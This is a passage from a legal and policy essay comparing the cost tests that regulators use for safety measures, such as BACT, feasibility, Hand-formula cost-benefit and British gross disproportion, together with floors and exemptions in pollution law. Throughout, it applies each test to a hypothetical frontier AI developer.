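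Two main methods could control the generator's nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction, or SCR, removes 90 percent of them by injecting ammonia or urea into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Low NOx removes 30 percent by changing the engine so that fuel and air mix better. As with controls A and B, the gap between the best option and the next was wide.

Alaska's environment department used the top-down method and ranked SCR first. Cominco estimated that SCR would cost $5,643 per ton removed. The department called this overstated and calculated $1,586 to $2,279 from Cominco's own data. In May 1999 it concluded that SCR was "technically and economically feasible" and that such costs were well within the normal range. Its engineers noted that similar diesel engines around the world already had SCR.

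The department then proposed to allow Low NOx anyway. Cominco had offered to fit it to all seven generators and calculated that this would lower total emissions by 396 tons a year more than fitting SCR to two of them. Gombos (2019) points out in *Alaska Dep't of Envtl. Conservation v. E.P.A* that EPA did not dispute that the plan would lower emissions overall. That is a fair criticism of a rule applied to one generator at a time. But the reduction depended on at least one generator standing idle. If all seven ran continuously, Cominco's plan would have increased emissions by 79 tons. EPA and the National Park Service objected that the state could not offset the new generator's pollution against cuts at generators outside the permit.

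In September the department dropped the offsetting argument but kept its conclusion, now on the ground that SCR would impose "a disproportionate cost" on the mine. It compared the mine to a rural electricity company that would have to raise its prices by 20 percent, and later cited four other diesel projects where controls had cost between nothing and $936 a ton. Yet it admitted that it could not judge how SCR would affect the mine's operation, profitability or competitiveness, because it did not have the figures.

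EPA suggested that the state analyse the effect on Cominco specifically. Cominco refused to hand over financial data, citing confidentiality, and said only that its debt "remains quite high" despite continuing profits. In December 1999 the department approved Low NOx without that analysis, relying on the mine's "world competitiveness" and its importance to the region's economy. EPA issued orders to stop the work but later allowed limited summer construction.

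The Supreme Court upheld EPA's orders by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that EPA may stop construction when a state's choice of BACT is unreasonable. States have considerable leeway, she wrote, but "maximum" and "achievable" limit it. Alaska could not admit that it knew nothing about the effect on the mine's competitiveness and then reject SCR because of that effect. There was no evidence that the mine would have to cut jobs or raise prices. The comparison with a rural electricity company was also weak, because the mine was the world's largest producer of zinc concentrate, whereas the electricity company would have had to pass its costs on to a few households.

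Justice Kennedy, dissenting with three colleagues, thought Congress had left the decision to the states. The Act requires the permitting authority to "determine" what is achievable, and he argued that to determine something is to settle it. Alaska had considered the listed factors and written two detailed reports, so in his view EPA simply disagreed with the state's conclusion. He thought that if EPA found the decision irrational, it should have taken part in the state's process and then gone to a state court. Instead, it stepped in after the deadline for comments. Kennedy also worried about the burden on applicants, citing an industry brief that said some permits cost up to $500,000 and complex projects wait five to seven years.

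His complaint about delay has some force, since Alaska had already spent eighteen months on the question. But states have their own reasons to be lenient. Alaska, for example, had helped pay for the expansion. When Congress passed the law in 1977, a House committee warned of "economic-environmental blackmail" by companies that would threaten to build in whichever state required the least of them. EPA's power to intervene weakens such threats. The agency had rarely used this power, and it knew of only two other reported court decisions about such orders.

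The ruling did not establish how much cost is too much. EPA did not claim the right to choose the control itself, and the Court left Alaska free to approve Low NOx again if it could support the choice with evidence. EPA had invited an analysis of Cominco's own finances, although its manual discourages that kind of argument. A company in real financial trouble might therefore have won by disclosing its finances, but Cominco chose not to do so. In July 2003 the state issued a permit requiring SCR, with the requirement to end if Alaska won the case.

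### Stricter and looser rules for new plants

The rule is stricter where the air already fails a national standard. A large new plant there must meet the lowest achievable emission rate. Congress defined this as the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's plan for that kind of plant, unless the owner shows that it is not achievable, and the strictest that such a plant has met in practice. The definition does not mention cost, although "achievable" may leave a little room for it. The owner must also obtain offsetting cuts in pollution from other sources.

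This stricter rule also affects clean areas. Any technology that a state has required under the rule must be included in a top-down BACT analysis, and it usually ranks first. A company in a clean area can still argue that the control is too expensive, but it has to begin by explaining why it should not do what a similar plant in a polluted city does.

EPA also sets national standards for new plants, industry by industry. The U.S. Code's *§ 7411. Standards of performance for new stationary sources* requires them to reflect the "best system of emission reduction", taking into account the cost of achieving the reduction. Congress left out a test for weighing that cost, so the courts supplied one. In *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit wrote that an acceptable system must not be "exorbitantly costly". In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), it said it would uphold EPA's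 choice unless the environmental or economic costs were exorbitant.

"Exorbitant" is a hard test for a company to meet. Under BACT, an applicant can succeed by showing that its costs are far higher than those of similar plants, but a company that challenges a national standard has to show costs that are closer to extreme. The test limits how much EPA may demand but doesn't require the agency to demand that much.

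On 14 September 2026, EPA used the freedom this leaves it to repeal most of its 2024 limits on power stations' greenhouse gas emissions. EPA (2026) said that the limits relied on technology that was not available at the necessary scale and pace, and that they would have burdened power stations with "unreasonable costs". The repealed rules included standards based on carbon capture for new gas-fired stations that run most of the time. EPA estimated the savings at up to $310 billion and proposed to repeal the remaining greenhouse gas limits for power stations. These national standards are one of the floors under BACT, so repealing one gives a state deciding on a permit more room to accept a weaker control on cost grounds.

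### Who has to go through the review

In March 2026, the official text of the Code still included the BACT definition with its cost qualifier. Several changes that year concerned which projects need a review and how quickly reviews proceed. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA issued guidance and proposed rules to speed up permits for data centres and their power supplies. The agency said that it was changing the procedure, not the pollution limits. In *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, which campaigns against the changes, counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could increase health risks from pollution, weaken protections or shift costs onto the public.

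The rules on which projects need review can matter as much as the standard, because a company whose project needs no review does not have to justify a weaker control. EPA's 1990 manual gives an example of a legitimate way to avoid review. A factory wants to add a new unit, and even after it closes one old unit, its emissions will rise by 72 tons a year, which is above the 40-ton threshold for a BACT review. If it also agrees to run another old unit for only four weeks a year, the net increase falls to less than 10 tons and the review no longer applies. The new unit may then have weaker controls than BACT would have required, although the factory has made real cuts elsewhere.

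In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's rule for deciding which changes to a plant trigger a new review. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process* reports that the judges rejected a challenge by environmental groups, finding the rule neither arbitrary nor inconsistent with the Clean Air Act. The policy dates from Scott Pruitt's time as head of EPA during President Trump's first term. *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the court left room for lawsuits over individual projects, so opponents can still argue that a particular plant needed a review.

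## Four ways to decide that a cost is too high

Courts and regulators mostly use one of four tests to decide whether a cost is too high. British ministers wavered between two of them, affordability and cost-benefit, when they explained BATNEEC.

A hypothetical frontier developer has revenue of $30 billion a year. It could adopt a safety measure that costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent. The expected benefit is the drop in probability times the size of the harm, which is 0.0002 × $1 trillion, or $200 million a year.

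| Test | The developer must adopt the measure unless... | The invented case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | the cost would threaten the survival of the firm or its industry | $300 million is 1 percent of revenue | Must adopt |
| Cost-benefit | the cost exceeds the value of the harm avoided | $300 million against $200 million | Excused |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 3 | the cost exceeds three times the value of the harm avoided | $300 million against $600 million | Must adopt |
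| Technical feasibility | nobody can do it | The measure exists and works | Must adopt |

Only the cost-benefit test excuses this developer. But a young company with revenue of $250 million might be excused under an affordability test, like the smelter that could not pay for its filter, even if the measure prevented $5 billion of harm a year.

### Affordability

American workplace law has a well-developed affordability test. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 calls for limits on toxic substances that protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA, the agency that sets these limits, cut the permitted level of lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Both the industry and the unions challenged the new standard in court.

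In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that OSHA had to make a reasonable estimate of what a limit would cost and show that this cost was unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A limit that met this condition was economically feasible even if it put some marginal firms out of business. The court upheld OSHA's lead limit for several industries, including smelting and battery making. For many others, it sent the question of feasibility back to OSHA because the agency had too little evidence that those industries could comply.

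A year later, textile manufacturers asked the Supreme Court for a cost-benefit test instead. OSHA had limited cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, and the manufacturers argued that it should have shown that the health benefits justified the expense. The Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It held that "feasible" meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. The Court accepted OSHA's finding that the industry as a whole would stay profitable.

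Both cases were about industries, whereas *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980) was about individual companies. Quarrying and coal companies argued that EPA should consider whether a company could afford the first national limits on water pollution before refusing it a variance. The Supreme Court held that EPA did not have to, because the agency had already considered cost when it set the limits for each industry, and Congress had expected some plants to close. For a second, stricter set of limits, the same statute did allow a variance based on the owner's "economic capability", as long as the plant kept making reasonable progress.

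Whether officials judge cost by firm or by industry would matter for AI, because a small developer's model might be as dangerous as a large one's. If they judged it by firm, the company with revenue of $250 million could go on training such models without the measure. If they judged it by industry, the company would have to pay for the measure or stop training them. But with so few frontier developers, the distinction is less clear. Losing one of five firms would change the industry's competitive structure, which the court in *Marshall* treated as a reason to call a limit infeasible.

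Revenue is also an unreliable guide to what a company can afford. A developer that spends more than it earns could argue that even 1 percent of revenue is too much, much as the Greek electricity company pointed to its losses.

### Cost-benefit

Negligence law, which lets people sue someone whose carelessness harmed them, offers the simplest statement of a cost-benefit test. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Under the Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should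 have had someone aboard during working hours.

In the AI case, the formula should compare the measure's $300 million cost with the expected harm the measure would prevent. The developer's whole risk is 0.10 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, and the measure would remove only a fifth of it, or $200 million. Since the measure costs more than that, the developer would not be negligent for omitting it. Comparing the cost with the whole $1 billion is an easy mistake that would lead to the opposite conclusion.

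Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, list four considerations in common law negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Judges rarely have precise probabilities, so they mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between precaution and risk. The loss of usefulness can be a precaution's biggest drawback. With a speed limit of 5 km per hour, few people would die on the roads, but driving would be of little use. An AI filter that refuses many legitimate requests also makes the system less useful, and the developer's budget for building the filter would not include that loss.

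Benefits pose a related difficulty, because regulators have to put a price on whatever a rule protects. *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned power stations that kill fish and other aquatic life when they draw in river water for cooling. The Clean Water Act requires "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" and does not mention cost. The most effective method, closed-cycle cooling, reuses the water and can prevent up to 98 percent of the deaths, but it would have cost existing stations at least $3.5 billion a year. EPA based its rule on cheaper methods costing $389 million a year, which would cut the deaths of animals trapped against the intake screens by 80 to 95 percent. It also allowed variances for stations whose costs would be significantly greater than the benefits.

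The Supreme Court upheld this approach. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had allowed EPA to compare costs with benefits but had not required it to. EPA's own $389 million rule would have failed a plain cost-benefit test on the available figures, because the agency had valued the benefits at only $83 million a year. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this figure covered only the 1.8 percent of aquatic life with commercial or recreational value. An estimate for all aquatic life was $735 million, which would have been enough for the rule to pass. For AI, the equivalent argument would be over how to value harms such as a loss of human control, which have no market price.

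The cost-benefit test also has more than one version, as the legal scholar Driesen (2011) points out in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*. One version requires a rule's total benefits to exceed its total costs. In the version economists regard as correct, regulators keep tightening the rule until the last dollar spent prevents only a dollar of harm.

Suppose the AI developer also has a testing programme that costs $100 million and prevents $900 million of harm. Together, the programme and the $300 million measure cost $400 million and prevent $1.1 billion of harm, so the package passes the first version. The $300 million measure still fails the second version, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. American officials face the same choice when they decide between average and incremental cost. The first version can also be too lenient, since a developer would pass by running the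 testing programme and ignoring every other worthwhile measure.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law tilts the comparison towards safety. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that to decide what is "reasonably practicable", an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to remove it. The employer is excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to the judgment, which is quoted in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, cost should also carry less weight as the risk grows.

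The employer had to prove that the cost was disproportionate, whereas in the American lead case the agency had to show that the industry could bear the cost.

The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, regulates workplace safety in Britain. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's view, puts the test as a formula. A company may omit a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

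In the invented AI case the ratio is 1.5, so the developer must adopt the measure if the factor is 1.5 or higher.

No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for choosing it. Its specialists start from figures that HSE gave to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to *ICAM do more* (Davy, 2018), industry and HSE generally accept a factor between 1 and 10 at onshore sites with major hazards. With a factor of 1, the test is an ordinary cost-benefit test.

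A factor of 10 would require the AI developer to spend up to $2 billion a year on the same reduction in risk. There is a good argument for using it. HSE guidance that Davy quotes treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the $1 trillion harm killed that many people, it would be expected once in 1,000 years without the measure and once in 1,250 years with it. Even the lower rate is four times the benchmark.

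The factor also leaves room for error. If the measure lowered the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.02, its benefit would be $100 million, and the measure would still just pass at a factor of 3. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they use a calculation to justify doing nothing more.

HSE also favours safety by discounting future costs more heavily than future safety benefits. It discounts costs by 3.5 percent a year but, in effect, discounts health and safety benefits by only 1.5 percent, because people value safety more as they become richer. A benefit worth £1 million in 20 years' time therefore counts as about £740,000 today, instead of about £500,000. This makes it easier to justify measures that cost money now and prevent accidents much later.

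The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same law to nuclear sites. Under its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), small and large operators have to meet the same standard, whether or not they can afford a measure. Lost profit does count as part of the sacrifice, so an AI developer under a similar rule could include the revenue it would lose by delaying a release. It could include only the additional loss. If a nuclear operator has to extend a planned shutdown by a week to install a measure, ONR counts the cost of that week, not of the whole shutdown.

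Neither regulator lets a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undermine established good practice. But ONR explains that "good" means good enough, and that best practice goes beyond what the law requires. A gross disproportion test is therefore not a "best available" standard by itself, and lawmakers who wanted such a standard would have to say which practices to start from. ONR also regards good practice as less helpful for new kinds of risk, where it expects operators to make a more detailed case. Much of frontier AI safety would involve such risks.

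Some British critics think the test demands too much. Policy Exchange, a think tank, says the ratios of 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 have dramatically affected how companies build nuclear power stations. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", taking account of the level of risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that a Supreme Court judge called the existing test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute in 2011. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, is not neutral, because it had proposed essentially the same replacement to the taskforce.

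The UK government accepted the principle of the taskforce's recommendations, but its plan is more cautious than the taskforce's wording. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry while maintaining the level of protection, and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. In *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway.

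### Technical feasibility

European rules for medical devices, which require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", come closest to a duty that ignores cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the European Commission insisted on reading that phrase literally. ISO 14971, an international standard for managing device risks, had treated it as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which let manufacturers weigh costs against benefits. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standard's 2012 European edition then explained that manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

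The private bodies that certify devices soon reported that nobody knew when to stop adding safety measures. A manufacturer can nearly always add one more alarm, test or backup. In the hypothetical AI case, the developer would have to adopt both the $300 million measure and a $3 billion measure that reduced risk by the same amount again.

Some advisers suggested that manufacturers keep their economic reasoning out of the official file. One trade magazine advised that anyone who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk "should create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino read this as advice to conceal cost-benefit analysis. They may be right, but a company could also have innocent reasons to keep its business risks apart from risks to patients. The quotation doesn't show how many manufacturers followed the advice. Still, a regulator that bans any mention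 of cost shouldn't expect companies to stop considering it, and will find their reasoning harder to check.

In practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has gone as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" means something close to current good practice in the industry. Companies choose their practices partly on cost, so cost still affects the standard, although no official has to judge whether a particular cost is too high. If the state of the art depends on what leading developers do, a race between them could also lower the legal standard for all of them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted from AI as it competed with OpenAI.

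The current European regulation on medical devices, from 2017, softens the literal reading in one respect. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. For example, a surgical tool that cuts with electric current would be safer at very low power, but it would no longer work, so the manufacturer need not reduce the power that far. A manufacturer may skip a measure that would make the device less useful to patients, but not one that would merely cost the manufacturer money.

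Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a gross disproportion test for AI, which they suggested as a compromise during the drafting of the EU AI Act. They argue that it suits a technology with a small chance of very grave harm, because the factor can rise with the risk. Companies would also have to defend their reasoning about cost openly. But someone has to choose the factor, and the Sizewell figures were rules of thumb for a mature industry with decades of accident data.

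### The dispute over feasibility analysis

American scholars have argued at length about whether regulators should use affordability tests, which they usually call "feasibility analysis", or cost-benefit tests. Under feasibility analysis, regulators identify a serious hazard and reduce it as far as they can without widespread economic disruption, Posner explained in *Against Feasibility Analysis* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They measure that disruption by lost profits, bankruptcies or plant closures.

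Masur and Posner (2010) argue in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that feasibility analysis has no moral justification and should have no place in regulation. They examined one OSHA rule and one EPA rule and concluded that the approach leads to both too much and too little regulation. A rich industry may have to spend more than preventing the harm is worth, while a poor one may avoid worthwhile measures.

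Driesen answers with an example in which preventing one painful death from cancer would cost television makers $10 million. If they sell a million sets a year, they can raise the price by $10 a set, and hardly anyone will notice. If the same $10 million closed much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, regulators could reasonably refuse to impose it. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two situations alike. Agencies using it would probably have rejected the rule in both, because American agencies usually valued a life at less than $10 million when Driesen was writing. Driesen thinks regulators should generally require the first expense and avoid the second.

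Driesen argues that Masur and Posner's complaint about too much and too little regulation assumes what they need to prove. They count a rule as excessive when its costs exceed its benefits, so by definition only a cost-benefit test could get the amount of regulation right. This is a good reply to the claim that feasibility analysis has no justification, but it does not settle how much a society should spend to prevent one death. A $10 price rise is trivial, but the combined price rises from hundreds of such rules would not be, and the money might save more lives elsewhere. Driesen partly concedes that costs add up by recommending that legislators review the total cost of whole programmes after the fact.

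The two sides also disagree about jobs. Masur and Posner regard the harm to workers as mostly temporary, and note that a company may close a plant and move its staff to another, or dismiss people while keeping the plant open. They say regulators concerned about jobs should count lost jobs directly. Driesen replies that plant closures do eliminate jobs, and cites research showing that people who lose their jobs remain less happy even after they find new ones. Extra consumption beyond a certain minimum does much less for people's well-being. Taking job losses seriously in a cost-benefit analysis would also require predicting closures, which would bring in all the difficulties of feasibility analysis.

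Several of Masur and Posner's objections are practical. Regulators can change the result by defining the industry more broadly or narrowly. They tend to rely on existing technology instead of pushing firms to invent something better. The result can also depend on the order in which regulators issue rules, because an industry that has already paid to comply with one rule may be unable to afford the next. Driesen accepts that agencies have often done feasibility analysis badly, but argues that cost-benefit analysis has the same flaws and also requires regulators to estimate and price the harm, which for AI would be largely guesswork.

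Masur and Posner later argued for stricter review of such estimates in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2017), which defends court decisions that rejected agencies' rules because the cost-benefit analysis behind them was inadequate. Stricter review might improve the estimates, but it would also give a company that disliked a safety rule another way to delay it.

Driesen's reasoning only partly fits AI. It supports imposing the $300 million measure, since a developer with 100 million paying customers could cover the cost by charging each of them $3 more a year. Driesen also writes in *The Feasibility Principle* that environmental compliance often costs an industry less than 1 percent of its profits. The case for sparing a developer that could not pay is weaker. Driesen would tolerate lax rules for a struggling industry partly because many industries contribute to the same pollution,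 so regulators can often compensate by being stricter with those that can afford it. But if a single model might cause a catastrophe, stricter rules for other developers would leave that model just as dangerous.

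## Floors, exemptions and deadlines: how cost clauses have been tightened and loosened

Once an official accepts that a safety measure costs too much, someone still has to decide what the company must do instead. The company might have to install the next best equipment, or it might be allowed to keep what it has or do nothing for five years. Legislators control this mainly through floors, exemptions and deadlines, which can matter more than the wording of the cost test. For example, a strict test with an easy exemption may protect people less than a lenient test with a firm floor.

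### A floor set by the best plants

In 1990, Congress defined the floor for toxic air pollution in section 112(d) of the US Clean Air Act as the average of the best-performing 12 percent of existing plants. EPA sets the floor first and considers cost only when deciding whether to go further, as the D.C. Circuit described in *National Lime Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The same court wrote in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001) that the floors "apply without regard to either costs" or the other factors that Congress listed.

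Suppose there are 50 cement kilns, and the best six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a toxic metal per tonne of cement. Their average is 4 grams, so every existing kiln has to emit no more than 4 grams per tonne, whatever that costs. EPA then considers whether kilns could get down to 2 grams, but it can leave the limit at 4 if the extra equipment would be too expensive.

Cost still has an indirect influence, because the owners of the best six kilns presumably chose controls they could afford. The floor therefore requires what several companies have already done while staying in business. This is much less demanding than the technical feasibility test, and it means EPA does not have to judge cost estimates at the first step.

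EPA still found ways to soften the floor. For some pollutants it set no limit, and in *National Lime* the court held that it had a clear duty to set one for each listed pollutant. *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland, 2002) describes another method, which EPA used for cement kilns and hazardous waste burners. The agency identified the control technology that the best plants used, then set the floor at the emissions of the worst plant in its data with that technology. It reasoned that any plant with the right equipment should be able to comply, given normal variation in performance. If 20 of the 50 invented kilns had the same filter as the best ones, and the worst of those 20 emitted 15 grams, the floor would have been 15 grams instead of 4.

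The court rejected this method in *Cement Kiln* because Congress had based the floor on what the best plants achieved, and EPA could not substitute what every plant with similar equipment could achieve. In 2007 the same court threw out EPA's floors for brick and ceramics kilns, partly because the agency had ignored the effect of clay on emissions. EPA had argued that a kiln's owner can't easily change the clay. The judges replied that the Act bases floors on what the best plants achieve, whether through equipment or luck with their raw materials.

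Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the 2007 result but noted that a floor based on other plants' results might be ruinously expensive for a plant with an awkward layout or the wrong clay, even though Congress had told EPA to require what is "achievable" after considering cost. He thought EPA could deal with this by putting such plants in a separate subcategory with its own floor. That approach is sensible but needs monitoring, because if a subcategory contains only dirty plants, even the best of them will set a lenient floor.

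Cost can also affect whether EPA sets a floor at all, even though the agency ignores cost when calculating the floor itself. Congress told EPA to regulate power stations' toxic emissions only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost when it made that finding. The agency had estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the direct benefits it could quantify at $4 million to $6 million, although it put the side benefits, mostly from less soot, at tens of billions.

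The Act has a separate formula for industries with fewer than thirty plants, which sets the floor at the average of the best five. EPA used this formula for steel mills, and its current rule covers eight mills with two parent companies (Judge Rao, *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). Five of eight mills is most of the industry, so the floor cannot be far above ordinary practice. A similar formula for frontier developers would have the same weakness, and two or three careless companies could pull the average down.

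### Ponds from 1982 as the "best available technology"

The Clean Water Act has no such formula for existing plants. EPA chooses the technology itself, under two standards. The older and weaker one, "best practicable control technology", requires the agency to compare total costs with benefits. The stricter one, "best available technology economically achievable", requires the agency to consider costs but not to compare them with benefits.

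Coal-fired power stations produce wastewater containing arsenic, mercury, selenium and other toxic substances, much of it from ash and from the scrubbers that clean their smoke. EPA's 1982 rules relied on ponds in which solid particles settle. In November 2015 the agency required modern treatment for most of this wastewater. But it kept the ponds as the "best available technology" for leachate, the liquid that seeps through ash landfills and ponds, and for "legacy" wastewater, meaning anything a station had produced before its new limits took effect.

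These were large exceptions. Leachate alone would have ranked as the country's 18th-largest source of water pollution, ahead of the coal mining industry. Environmental groups sued, and in April 2019 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both parts of the rule in *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA*.

The judges considered ponds outdated, relying mostly on EPA's own findings. The agency had called ponds "largely ineffective" at removing toxic pollutants, especially dissolved metals, which do not settle. It had rejected ponds for the same kinds of wastewater produced after the deadline. It had also described better methods as affordable, widely available and already in use at some stations. The standard is supposed to reflect the single best-performing plant in an industry, and the rule contained no evidence that the ponds came from such a plant.

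EPA had argued that it lacked data on how well modern treatment would work on the mixed wastewater that stations often keep in one pond. The court answered that EPA had more than thirty years of data on ponds, all of it showing poor results. For leachate, EPA had also argued that the volume of pollution was small compared with the industry's total. According to the Federal Register (2025), the court found that the statutory factors did not authorise this reasoning and that EPA had improperly merged the stricter standard with the weaker one.

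No power company had needed to argue that better treatment was too expensive, because EPA had already excused the whole industry when it chose the technology. Under the top-down method for air permits, by contrast, an applicant has to explain why it should not use the most effective control. A legislature that tightens its cost clause may achieve little if officials can define an old method as the best one.

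The court struck down the ponds but left EPA to choose a replacement, which took five years. In 2024 the agency set a zero-discharge limit for leachate that stations collect, and numerical limits on mercury and arsenic for "unmanaged" leachate that escapes into groundwater. In May 2026 it proposed to undo the limits for unmanaged leachate. According to EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Steam Electric Power Generating Point* (2026), the 2024 treatment requirement was economically unachievable, and the proposal would save $446 million to $1,090 million a year. Permit officials would instead set limits site by site, as Wastewater Digest's *EPA proposes revised steam electric wastewater discharge limits* explains. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Steam Electric* (2026), former EPA staff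 call this an exemption from the mercury and arsenic limits.

One reason EPA gives is that its 2024 estimate left out the cost of capturing and pumping the contaminated groundwater. That would be a serious mistake, since ash ponds often cover more than 50 acres. Its concern that closed power stations have no revenue to pay for treatment is less persuasive, because a closed station can belong to a company with other income, and the station earned money while the ash was piling up. EPA also cites a shortage of data again, this time to justify case-by-case limits rather than ponds. It told a court that it expected to finish the rule by the end of 2026, but it had not done so by early December.

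### Exemptions for a single plant

Europe's derogation excuses an individual plant from the general limit if its location, local environment or technical characteristics make compliance too expensive. The 2010 version of Article 15(4) of the Industrial Emissions Directive required an assessment showing "disproportionately higher costs compared to the environmental benefits". "Disproportionately" suggests that the cost must exceed the benefit by some margin, as in the British gross disproportion test, but the directive did not specify the margin, so each national authority could choose its own.

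The directive limited these exemptions. A derogation could not allow emissions above the fixed limits in the directive's annexes, which cover large combustion plants among others, and the authority had to ensure that the plant caused no significant pollution. The public had a right to comment before the authority decided, and the authority had to publish its reasons.

Despite these safeguards, Bulgaria's national environment agency granted a generous derogation in December 2018 to Maritsa East 2, a state-owned coal station with a capacity of 1,620 megawatts, allowing it to exceed the European limits. BTA's *Supreme Administrative Court Revokes Emissions Derogation for Maritsa East 2 Power Plant* reports, citing Greenpeace Bulgaria, that the station's emissions could reach almost double the legal limit for sulphur dioxide and over four times the limit for mercury. The derogation had no end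 date. The surrounding area already had trouble meeting European air quality standards for sulphur dioxide.

Environmental groups challenged the permit and lost in the first court. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether authorities may grant a derogation where the air already breaches those standards. The EU court held in *Sdruzhenie „Za Zemyata“* (2023), case C-375/21, that authorities may not do so if the extra pollution could contribute to a breach. The ruling, quoted in SeeNews' *Bulgaria should not have granted TPP derogation from air pollution norms*, also forbids a derogation that conflicts with the official plan for cleaning up the air.

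The ruling gives the cost clause a harm-based floor. An operator cannot use the cost of a scrubber, however high, to justify air pollution above legal limits. But this floor exists only where lawmakers have set a standard for the surrounding environment. Europe has no legal limit for mercury in outdoor air, so the ruling would have done less about the station's mercury if its sulphur dioxide had been within legal limits. A similar floor would be difficult to set for AI models because there is no accepted figure for a tolerable level of risk from them.

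The case also shows how long an exemption can outlast the argument for it. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, welcomed the March judgment in *EU Court ruling “watershed moment” for coal-heavy regions* (2023), but by August a Bulgarian court had let the station keep operating (ClientEarth, 2023). A court in Stara Zagora later annulled the derogation, and the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the annulment in a final ruling. By then the station had benefited from the weaker limits for well over four years.

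ClientEarth cites an estimate that three quarters of the health damage would occur in countries neighbouring Bulgaria. A national authority has a strong reason to consider what a state-owned company would have to pay, and much less reason to count asthma in northern Greece. A country that hosts a frontier AI developer could likewise give too little weight to harm abroad if it alone decided whether a safety measure was worth its cost.

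European governments tightened the derogation through Directive 2024/1785. Authorities may no longer grant one that could endanger compliance with environmental quality standards, so the Maritsa principle is now part of the directive. The 2010 text required them to reconsider a derogation whenever they reconsidered the permit, and they must now also do so at least every four years. The European Commission must also produce a standard method for deciding when costs are disproportionate, which should leave authorities less room to choose whichever calculation suits a local employer.

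The same directive added another exemption for crises, such as a severe shortage of energy or essential equipment, but only for a matter of months. In December 2025 the Commission proposed an "environmental omnibus" to reduce paperwork under several laws. For industrial plants, it mainly targeted management and planning duties, such as operators' plans for becoming cleaner by 2050.

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act allows a more political kind of exemption. The President can exempt a plant from a toxic air pollution standard for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet it is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. Cost is not a ground for exemption. In April 2025 President Trump exempted 68 coal-fired power stations from limits that EPA had tightened the year before. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*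 summarises a lawsuit in which environmental groups argue that he ignored available controls and issued the exemptions without the findings on individual plants that the Act requires. A judge put the case on hold in September 2025.

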